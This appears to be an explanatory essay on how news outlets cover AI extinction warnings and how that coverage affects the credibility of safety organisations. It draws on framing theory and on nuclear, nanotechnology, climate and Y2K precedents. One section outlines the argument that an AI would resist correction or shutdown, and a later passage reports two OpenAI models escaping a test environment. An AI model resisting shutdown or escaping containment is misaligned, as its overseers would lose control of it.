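# Press hostility to AI risk claims and its effects on coverage and on the credibility of safety organisations

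## What AI risk claims are, who makes them and who reports them

An AI risk claim is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Researchers discussed the idea for years before it reached general news in 2023. Since then, company executives, their employees, university scientists and non-profit groups have made such claims, and journalists have repeated, questioned, mocked or ignored them. Hostile coverage might make readers doubt the danger and distrust the people who warn of it. That distrust would be a serious problem for organisations whose influence depends largely on public trust.

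It is unclear how hostile the press is to AI risk claims. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reviewed the research for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, and concluded that reporters on AI mostly follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value. Some critics accuse journalists of accepting the warnings without question. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complained that the technology industry had talked the press into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish".

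### The argument behind the claims

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A catastrophe can be much less severe, but people on both sides of the AI risk debate use the terms loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who criticises the whole discussion, blurs "existential threats" with "long-term risks". A reporter relying on such sources can easily put "extinction" in the headline of a story about a smaller risk.

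Swoboda and colleagues begin the main argument with the difficulty of saying exactly what an AI system should aim at. A slightly wrong instruction can have perverse results, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, because these things help it achieve the goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system that could improve its own design might also pass human intelligence quickly. Its makers would at some point notice that it was not doing what they meant and try to correct it or switch it off. The system would then resist, and because it would be better than they are at planning and persuasion, they would probably lose.

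A second route to disaster needs no such system: people could use AI to make, say, a lethal pathogen. But the first route dominates the literature and is harder for journalists to check, since it concerns machines more capable than any that exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench useless measures and one that waits may leave society exposed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its digest of the assessment that some experts find a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. Because of this disagreement, a reporter on deadline, who faces a smaller version of the same dilemma,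 cannot resolve it by consulting one more expert.

### How the claims reached general news

AI risk claims first received heavy press coverage after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which it dates to 22 March of that year. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They were worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as extinction and "loss of control of our civilization". When Business Insider covered the letter, it had 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It later received more than 31,000.

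Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, replied in *Time* the same month that six months was far too short. His essay, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The essay came up at a White House press briefing within days.

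On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a warning that the heads of the AI companies themselves had signed. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced the one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, deliberately kept the statement to twenty-two words. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) repeated his remark to the New York Times that a long list of proposed remedies "dilutes the message". The statement's brevity attracted more than 350 signatories, but it also left reporters to work out for themselves what the danger was and what anyone should do about it.

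Warnings continued through 2024 and 2025, mostly as resignations and books, and multiplied in 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* starts its chronology in January, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a serious challenge to civilisation. In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, and in September the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew more attention than any earlier warning. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the timing of the warnings had changed more than their content, because public opinion had turned against data centres early that year. His explanation is plausible, though he made it after the event. Reporters in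 2026 also had incidents to write about, which they had mostly lacked in 2023. The July letter, for example, followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment.

### Who makes the claims

A claimant is anyone who makes an AI risk claim in public. The best known are the company leaders Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They also have the most obvious commercial interest, since talk of enormous power can help to sell a product. Researchers at these companies draw salaries from them and often hold shares, but some say things that embarrass their employers. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior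 people at AI developers tend to be more concerned.

The third group is academics such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Safety organisations are non-profits, campaign groups, evaluators and public institutes whose main work is reducing risks from AI. They include the Center for AI Safety and the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff ran the secretariat for the assessment that Bengio chaired. AI companies do not count, even if they employ many safety researchers. Campaigners, who may work inside a safety organisation or on their own, press for a particular measure, as Yudkowsky did in *Time*.

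Readers confuse these groups partly because their members sign the same documents. When the Center for AI Safety published a statement in May 2023, its own headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn". The New York Times headline was *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), and the German broadcaster DW used *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). IT Brew (2023), a trade publication, said the list read like "a who's who of corporate leaders". Each description fits some of the signatories. The centre listed three laboratory chiefs, but also the writers of the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. A reader who saw only the news headlines could have taken a non-profit's statement for an industry announcement.

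People also move between groups or belong to two at once. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Bengio holds a university post and works with LawZero, a non-profit. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the philosophical analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, lists both a Belgian university and the Future of Life Institute as affiliations. Readers may want to know this because the paper defends talk of existential risk against its critics. Writers also use labels that blur the differences between groups. The University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* puts Musk, Hinton and Altman in one "AI safety camp", although Musk and Altman run competing companies and Hinton runs none. Schneier on Security (2023) partly blames the factions themselves, which more often promote their own view than admit that others exist.

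Confusing one claimant with another matters because an objection that is fair to one may be irrelevant to the other. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball's essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, treats the extinction claim as a story that the AI industry has imposed. That might be a reason to doubt Altman, but it is a poor reason to doubt a professor who has nothing to sell. It also overlooks the non-profits and academics who were making the claim before the companies took it up.

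### Who reports them

An outlet is any publication or programme that carries news or comment to the public, from a national broadcaster to one person's newsletter. The focus of a story depends a good deal on who writes it. Technology reporters cover AI daily and know the companies well. General news desks cover AI when something happens, and tend to report it as an event. For example, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) stays close to what Coxon said and adds that others inside and outside the industry share the concern. Business desks ask who gains. They may matter more than one would guess, since Canadian researchers cited by Nielsen found that newspapers there covered AI more as business than as science.

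Political outlets began covering AI risk later, as the warnings led to bills and speeches. The trade press, including IT Brew and The Next Web, writes for people who work in technology. There are also a few specialist outlets, such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945 and which now covers AI alongside nuclear weapons and climate change. Opinion columnists and independent newsletter writers such as Bode have the most freedom to argue, and they write much of the sharpest criticism of AI risk claims.

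Generalising about "the press" is risky. On 10 September 2026 *Fortune* published both Lichtenberg's analysis of why Coxon's warning had spread and a more impatient piece by its senior AI reporter, Forlini (2026), who objected that Coxon had not told the public what to do. Counting columns together with news reports will make newsrooms look more hostile than their reporting is.

### Scrutiny, hostility and neglect

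Many stories simply relay a claim. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), for example, consists largely of the researchers' own words. A journalist who challenges or ignores a claim may be doing any of four things.

One is disputing the evidence. In ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, grants that AI could cause human extinction but argues that this would be extremely difficult to bring about. This is ordinary scrutiny, even when it is blunt. Forlini's question about what the public should do belongs here too.

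Press hostility includes motive attacks, in which a writer argues that readers should discount a claim because of the interests or ties of the person making it. For example, a business column in The Irish Times, *Forget Skynet, AI is more likely to terminate low-pay jobs* (2023), called it "interesting" that many of those predicting disaster had also invested heavily in AI. Press hostility also includes ridicule, as in the headline of Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

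The fourth is neglect. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning in a post that "the world is in peril". The post drew roughly a million views in two days, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg offers these figures as a sign of how little earlier warnings registered. They measure reach on X rather than newspaper coverage, so they are only a rough guide to what editors did. Neglect is also distinct from scrutiny and hostility. A newsroom may print nothing because it is hostile, bored or short of staff, and readers can't tell which from the lack of coverage alone.

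A single article can mix several kinds of criticism, so it makes more sense to classify passages than whole articles. Ball's piece has a mocking headline, but its summary makes one point about evidence (most predictions by people in AI have been wrong) and another about position (working in the industry makes them less reliable). The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms is also hard to classify, because it concerns the claim's effects rather than its truth. Lennard (2026) makes this complaint about data centres and military AI in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. On its own, the complaint is a fair question about priorities, but it becomes an attack on motive when a writer adds that the claimant means to distract.

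Scrutiny is hardest to distinguish from hostility when the subject is money. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cites the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz's observation that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. The reporter asked the centre about it and got no immediate reply. This is scrutiny, because the question has a factual answer. The same article ends with the columnist Brian Merchant's remark that for someone like Altman "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". Merchant had written this about a chief executive in March, but in the article, at the end of May, it cast doubt on a statement that Hinton and hundreds of others had signed.

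Quotations also make it hard to tell whether a story is hostile. The linguist Emily Bender joked that people should pull the mask off the "AI bros", as Scooby-Doo does with a monster, and a writer at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted her. When the Columbia Journalism Review suggested to the *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, that the article was sceptical, he answered that it had merely noted that opinions differ. His answer is reasonable, because a reporter who quotes a hostile remark alongside other views has not necessarily adopted it. Anyone counting hostile stories therefore has to decide case by case.

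### From the claim to the claimant's reputation

Credibility is how far an audience thinks a source is both competent and honest, which is different from whether the audience agrees with what the source says. In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, an October 2026 post on the American political site Talking Points Memo, the writer accepts that the risks may be real and finds a RAND report's proposals sensible. But the report's footnotes led overwhelmingly to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others around them, and the writer does not trust their values or reasoning.

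People who make risk claims can also be honest without being competent to judge them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts his testimony about what people at AI companies believe. But he rejects the idea that such people know how a machine would go about exterminating humanity. Readers without Marcus's background have less basis for judging whom to believe, a difficulty Linehan (2026) raises in the title of a media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*

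A warning affects its maker's reputation through a series of steps. Someone makes a claim and then deals with reporters, who may get an interview, a document or no reply. Reporters and editors choose a frame, meaning what they present as the problem, who caused it and what should follow, and they publish a story. The audience comes to believe the claim more or less than before. It also revises its trust in the claimant, which affects how reporters and readers receive the claimant's next warning. Some claims reach the audience without going through the press first. Coxon, for example, posted directly on X, and many people read him there before any newspaper had framed his claim for them.

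Hostile coverage would harm safety organisations only if it were common enough for the audience to see it and if it lowered trust in the claimant as well as belief in the claim. Because readers often mistake a non-profit's statement for a company's, researchers would still need to find out whose reputation had suffered.

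## How newsrooms have reported warnings of technological catastrophe

Newspapers often explain AI by comparing it with older dangers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of three newspapers, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, between 2020 and 2023. All three commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Sociologists had by then spent decades studying how journalists handle such subjects, though they drew mostly on coverage of wars, foreign crises and pollution. None of their theories was developed to explain coverage of extinction warnings, so what the theories predict about it has to be inferred, and some of the inferences are shaky.

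### What the writer selects

*Issue Framing, Agenda Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) begins with Walter Lippmann's 1922 proposal that people form a picture of the world outside. For AI risk, nearly all of that picture comes from other people's accounts, because hardly anyone has first-hand experience of a machine that escapes control.

Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A frame need not do all four of these things, and one sentence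 can do several.

The extinction statement of May 2023 describes a problem and briefly outlines a remedy, but it doesn't identify a cause or assign blame. On Entman's account, the reporter will fill those gaps, or readers will fill them from what they already believe. A story that names the companies as the cause is about recklessness, while one that names international competition makes the companies look more like they were forced to race, though the signatories had endorsed neither explanation.

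Entman took his clearest evidence from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the safer programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, only 22 per cent chose it. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade could likewise be reported as an almost 90 per cent chance that it does not, though a newspaper seems unlikely to word it that way. The experiment tested how wording affected a single choice, not how months of news from many outlets affect readers. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers' thinking.

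An editor must choose to cover a warning before anyone can frame it. Researchers use the term "news values" for the qualities that make editors choose one event over another. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) examined how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and proposed the classic list of twelve factors. An event is more likely to be covered if it is negative, surprising and easy to understand, if it involves powerful people, and if it happens quickly enough to fit a daily paper's schedule.

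An extinction warning meets most of Galtung and Ruge's criteria for news, but the danger it describes does not fit their criterion that an event unfold within a news cycle. The danger, if real, builds up over years without producing anything to photograph, while a letter or a resignation happens on a particular day. The criteria therefore predict that newsrooms will cover the people who warn much more than the danger, and that later warnings will need a more famous signatory or a more alarming number than the first to get coverage.

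Conflict also helps a subject get into the news, and its absence can keep a subject out. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) examines Wisconsin's 2016 repeal of its ban on new nuclear plants, which the news media largely missed. Coverage of any opposition was lacking, and interviews with political and industry public relations staff suggested a concerted effort to frame the repeal. A reporter who calls a critic after every AI risk claim may just be trying to get the story printed, in which case the article will look more combative than the reporter is.

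### Whose disagreement counts

Daniel Hallin's study of American reporting of the Vietnam War, *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), divides the subjects of news into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel no need for an opposing view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which covers disputes that mainstream politics recognises, such as those between parties, journalists try to be balanced. In the sphere of deviance, journalists ignore, or expose and mock, people and views that the mainstream thinks unworthy of a hearing.

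Hallin's scheme offers an explanation of ridicule that has little to do with a reporter's personal dislike. Reporters mock the claim that AI will kill everyone while respectable opinion treats it as cranky, and give it balanced coverage once ministers and Nobel laureates repeat it. The scheme would predict a change of tone after the extinction statement. Different parts of a warning can also fall into different spheres. A newsroom may take for granted that AI is becoming powerful, treat the size of the danger as a fair dispute, and regard Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centres as beyond discussion.

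Entman gives the run-up to the 1991 Gulf War as a political example of this. American leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and news reports presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Other proposals were not newsworthy by ordinary journalistic standards, so they won few supporters and leaders felt no pressure to consider them. Campaigners for a halt to AI development could be in the same position even if every story about them were fair. The weakness of Hallin's scheme is that researchers usually infer the sphere from the coverage, so it is unsurprising that the coverage fits.

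In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), W. Lance Bennett argued that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range they find in mainstream government debate. In the *New York Times*' coverage of American aid to the Nicaraguan contras in the 1980s, opposition to the policy rose and fell with opposition in Congress. If the same is true of AI, extinction warnings will get sustained, serious coverage when politicians divide over them, and will otherwise be covered occasionally as curiosities. Political reporters took up the subject later, after bills and speeches, which fits this prediction.

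But Bennett was explaining coverage of foreign policy, where the government has most of the information, whereas in AI the companies have it. Reporters may then index their stories to the disagreements among executives and leading researchers, which would make coverage industry-led without anybody intending it. Reporters would also quote safety organisations mainly when some powerful person already agreed with them.

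### Why attention rises and falls

Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next, they realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest gradually declines until the issue enters a long last stage, in which it gets little attention but more than it did before the public discovered it. Institutions created during the enthusiastic stage usually survive, and the issue can occasionally regain public interest.

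Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, it arose from arrangements that benefited many, and it was not exciting for long. AI risk meets the first two conditions but fits the third less well, because extinction is an exciting subject and attention to AI risk returned strongly in 2026 after a burst in 2023. Downs allowed for such returns but gave no way to predict their timing or size. The third stage of his account is more useful to safety organisations. It suggests that sympathy will fall when a warning turns into a proposal that requires sacrifices, such as giving up a useful product.

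Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain why some small hazards cause an uproar while some large ones do not. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) they compared news of a risk to a signal passing through stations, including scientists, reporters, campaign groups and public agencies, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The resulting behaviour has further effects, such as lost sales, new regulation and distrust of institutions, which spread from the people first affected to a whole industry. An accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause great alarm without killing anyone if people take it as a sign that the experts have lost control.

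On this theory, a bare warning is a weak signal because nothing has happened. A modest incident that seems to confirm the warning can be a much stronger one, such as the reported escape of two OpenAI models that preceded the July 2026 letter. The theory also predicts that distrust will spread. If a warning proves wrong or looks self-serving, people may have less trust in everyone who resembles the person who made it. But the framework allows for weakening as well as strengthening, so it can describe almost any outcome afterwards. It is more useful for suggesting what to examine than for predicting what will happen.

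### Technopanic and criti-hype

Some critics think reporters exaggerate the danger of frightening technologies and so hold back something useful, while others think reporters exaggerate the technologies' power and so help their makers.

The first criticism comes from the work of Stanley Cohen, a British sociologist who studied the press reaction to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) he described a recurring sequence. A group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians man "the moral barricades", and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The panic sometimes fades and is remembered only in folklore, but it sometimes leads to changes in the law.

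Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, applied this idea to technology in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to the emergence or use of media or technologies, especially by the young. That definition also covers justified alarm. The charge of exaggeration comes from a second concept, threat inflation, which he borrowed from foreign policy studies, where it means an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

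Thierer broke such arguments into steps, using violent video games as his example. The argument is that violent games make children violent, that children who play them will therefore commit violence, and that nobody should let them play. He replied that the evidence for the first premise is disputed, that other causes may explain the violence, that children differ, and that parents have remedies short of a ban. He set out the case for regulating computer networks in the same form: attacks will grow more sophisticated and one will eventually be catastrophic, so government must act soon. An extinction warning can be put in almost the same words. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called 2023 and early 2024 banner years for panics about AI.

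P. A. J. Waddington objected to moral panic theory in 1986 on the grounds that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without an independent measure of the problem. His objection is especially strong for AI. Comic books had decades of readers to study, but there is no such record for a machine more capable than any that exists, so a critic who calls the alarm excessive has assumed an answer to the question in dispute. The list of past panics is also selective. It includes dime novels, films and video games but omits asbestos and leaded petrol, where the warnings were right. Even Thierer's cybersecurity example has held up only in part. The NotPetya malware of 2017 fell short of a "digital Pearl Harbor", but it did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

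The theory also fits AI badly because Cohen's folk devils were teenagers with little power to answer back, while the supposed villains in warnings about human extinction from AI run some of the richest companies in the world. Several of them have signed such a warning.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American AI regulation, credits the idea to him and defines it as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype of the technology it attacks. The paper concerns systems that, in its view, cannot do what their sellers promise, such as software that reads emotions from faces. Senator Jeff Merkley objected that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The paper answers that his objection might lead to a ban at protests while leaving job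 applicants exposed to the same software and reinforcing the manufacturers' claim that it works. It uses borrowed phrases to contrast "wishful worries" about a mythical technology with "actual agonies" from the real one.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the phrase "wishful worries" to existential risk. According to the paper, imagined threats overshadow urgent ones, redirect money and attention, and strengthen calls for unregulated progress. Vinsel has made a related complaint, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that academics who decry technology's harms often study the latest hyped invention, which few people yet use, and neglect what is hurting people now. On the page for Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which had Vinsel as a guest, the hosts admitted that their own technology desk was often fond of criti-hype,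 which they called a kind of "techno doomerism".

The emotion-reading case is persuasive because there is good reason to think the product does not work. The charge of criti-hype depends on the maker's claim being false, since a critic who accepts a true claim is being accurate. The charge therefore gets weaker as AI systems do more of what their makers said they would. Someone can also warn about future systems without believing the advertisements for present ones. The claim that talk of existential risk encourages unregulated progress is hard to reconcile with the best-known warnings, which asked for a pause or a complete halt. Anyone who makes that claim needs some evidence that the warnings helped the industry.

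A newspaper that prints an extinction warning can expect complaints from critics of technopanics and from critics of criti-hype. Thierer lists diversion from more serious risks among the dangers of technopanics, and the critics of criti-hype say much the same. But Thierer wants lawmakers to hold back, while *To Be, Or Not To Be?* calls for them to intervene more, on different grounds.

### Nuclear power and the change of frame

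*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, is the best-known study of how the press framed a dangerous technology. They followed American coverage from 1945 to the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, sampling television network news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns around important moments. They sorted the coverage into "packages", each with "a central organizing idea", as quoted in *News framing*, a later review of framing research.

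The first package presented nuclear energy as progress. After Hiroshima, and especially after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, Americans heard about two atoms, one for destruction and one for prosperity. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes the peaceful atom as almost a sedative for fears of the bomb. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the accident got little coverage, which Gamson and Modigliani connected with the lack of any established rival to the progress package.

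Rival frames appeared in the 1970s. After the oil embargo of 1973, supporters presented nuclear power as a route to energy independence. Some opponents argued that it was not worth the money. Others argued that the companies behind it answered to nobody, which Gamson and Modigliani called the public accountability package. A more fatalistic package, runaway, held that people had started the technology and could no longer control it. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, runaway and public accountability prevailed in reports of the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The old frame did not begin to recover until 2001. *Two Paradigmatic Waves of Public Discourse on Nuclear Waste* (Pajo, 2016) found a similar break in 64 years of *New York Times* coverage, with optimism about waste lasting until 1969 and a second wave following it.

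Critics of nuclear power had been making their case for years before the accident at Three Mile Island gave them an audience. In *Harrisburg*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader recalled spending nearly an hour with the editor-in-chief of *Time*, almost six years earlier, urging him to run a cover story on the dispute over nuclear plants. *Time* ran its first one after the accident. Nader was a committed opponent of the industry and so not a neutral judge of what *Time* should have printed, but such a delay would be expected if editors favour events over hazards that have not yet caused one.

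It is less clear how much the coverage changed opinion. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the accident as evidence that a single event can have a large effect. It reports that before the accident about 60 per cent of the public supported building nuclear plants in the United States and about 30 per cent opposed it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 58 per cent of Americans polled in 1971 would accept a plant in their own community, while in 1980 some 63 per cent were opposed and 28 per cent willing. These polls asked different questions, since a person can favour nuclear power without wanting a plant nearby. The same article noted that opinion had been turning throughout the 1970s, so the accident and its coverage cannot explain the whole decline. Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion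 as parallel systems that affect each other, rather than claiming that one simply drives the other.

Some observers thought the press had been hostile to nuclear power rather than to those who warned about it. The Los Angeles Times cited a 13-year study of seven major outlets by political scientist S. Robert Lichter's research centre, which judged the coverage unfair and predominantly negative. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, pointed out that most scientific experts continued to support the technology while the public turned against it. They blamed the mass media, activists and concerned citizens for taking the decision away from professionals. This argument is serious, but it treats expert opinion as the standard for fair coverage, and experts on reactor physics do not necessarily know whether a company will maintain its valves.

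### Grey goo and Eric Drexler's reputation

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny assemblers that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He was mostly enthusiastic, but he also warned that self-copying machines might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust, which he called the "gray goo" problem.

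The phrase "grey goo" became famous much later. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used it in a *Wired* essay that urged researchers to give up some kinds of work. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a murderous swarm. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, and he complained the next year that he had never used the expression. The story probably appealed to editors because it had a monster, a prince and a two-word name.

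The coverage did Drexler little good. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's molecular assemblers were impossible because the tools for placing single atoms would be too bulky and too sticky. In letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". The same month, the United States enacted a large programme of nanotechnology research. An earlier version of the bill included a study of Drexler's molecular manufacturing, but the final law replaced it with a study of molecular self-assembly, a different and less contentious subject. By 2004 Drexler regretted having coined the phrase "grey goo". That year he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that useful molecular factories would need no free-roaming replicators.

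Drexler blamed much of this on the fear of grey goo. He argued that research leaders had found it convenient to deny that his machines were possible, because admitting it would have meant defending their budgets against that fear. This is plausible, but Smalley also had chemical objections, and Drexler may have lost standing because colleagues thought his science was wrong. The episode does not show how much each cause contributed. The warning damaged Drexler's standing among scientists and funders but did not frighten the public much. When Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 Americans in 2004, they found that people knew little about nanotechnology and were more hopeful than worried. The risk that respondents most wanted to avoid was loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices.

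The story also did not obviously distract from real hazards. In June 2003, a few weeks after the headlines about the prince, the British government commissioned a study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their 2004 report set aside self-replicating machines and concentrated on the safety of manufactured nanoparticles, which were already in use. The timing alone cannot show that the scare prompted the study, but the case counts against the view that speculative fears must crowd out practical ones.

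### Measuring balance in climate coverage

Climate change is the precedent that people who warn about AI are most likely to cite, because a study measured how reporting on it departed from the science. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) argued that reporters misled readers by being even-handed. They drew on earlier researchers who had called balance "a surrogate for validity checks" because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim, and so quotes someone on each side.

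They searched four leading American newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, for articles published from 1988 to 2002 that contained the term "global warming". Leaving out opinion columns, letters and reviews, they found 3,543 articles and took a sample of 636. They coded each relevant article for how it covered whether humans contribute to warming and what anyone should do about it. In a pilot test, they agreed on 93 per cent of their codings.

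| How the article treated the subject | Share of relevant articles |
|---|---|
| **Human causes (340 articles)** | |
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both views, with emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with emphasis on doubt about human causes | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |
| **What to do (367 articles)** | |
| Roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent action | 78.20% |
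| Mainly cautious or voluntary action | 11.17% |
| Mainly immediate or mandatory action | 10.63% |

In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised human causes of climate change, much as scientists did. From 1990, balanced articles were common enough every year that coverage differed significantly from the scientific position, even though the scientific case was getting stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff attributed the change to politics and to a small group of well-publicised sceptics. Government officials had also overtaken scientists as newspapers' most-cited sources. Later in the period, industry groups drafted a plan with a $600,000 media budget and proposed to measure its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The change in coverage is close to what Bennett would expect, since newspapers became divided after politicians did.

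Two posts on the weblog Inkstain objected to Boykoff and Boykoff's study. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that reporters gave false balance to the science, but complains that the study confused what scientists know with what governments should do. The complaint seems right, because equal space for voluntary and mandatory measures can be a fair account of a political argument. The 78 per cent figure is therefore much weaker evidence of bias than the 53 per cent. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) adds that surveys had repeatedly found the American public accepting the scientific consensus. If so, years of balanced articles had not persuaded most people that the science was evenly divided, an effect the study did not measure. Maxwell Boykoff found in a follow-up study that false balance had largely disappeared from American newspapers by 2006.

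### The disaster that did not happen

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and people soon began to call the millennium bug, or Y2K, a hoax.

When repairs prevent a predicted disaster, the result looks the same as a false alarm. Sceptics of the Y2K warnings noted that countries which had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Defenders could reply that these countries used software that its American makers had already fixed, and that some of the remaining errors were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The repairs were probably necessary and some of the spending was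 probably wasted, but the small number of failures doesn't show how much. A safety organisation that helped to prevent an AI disaster would have the same trouble proving it, as would a critic trying to show that there had never been a danger. Whether people would then trust those who gave the warning less has to be tested by experiment.

### How far the precedents resemble AI

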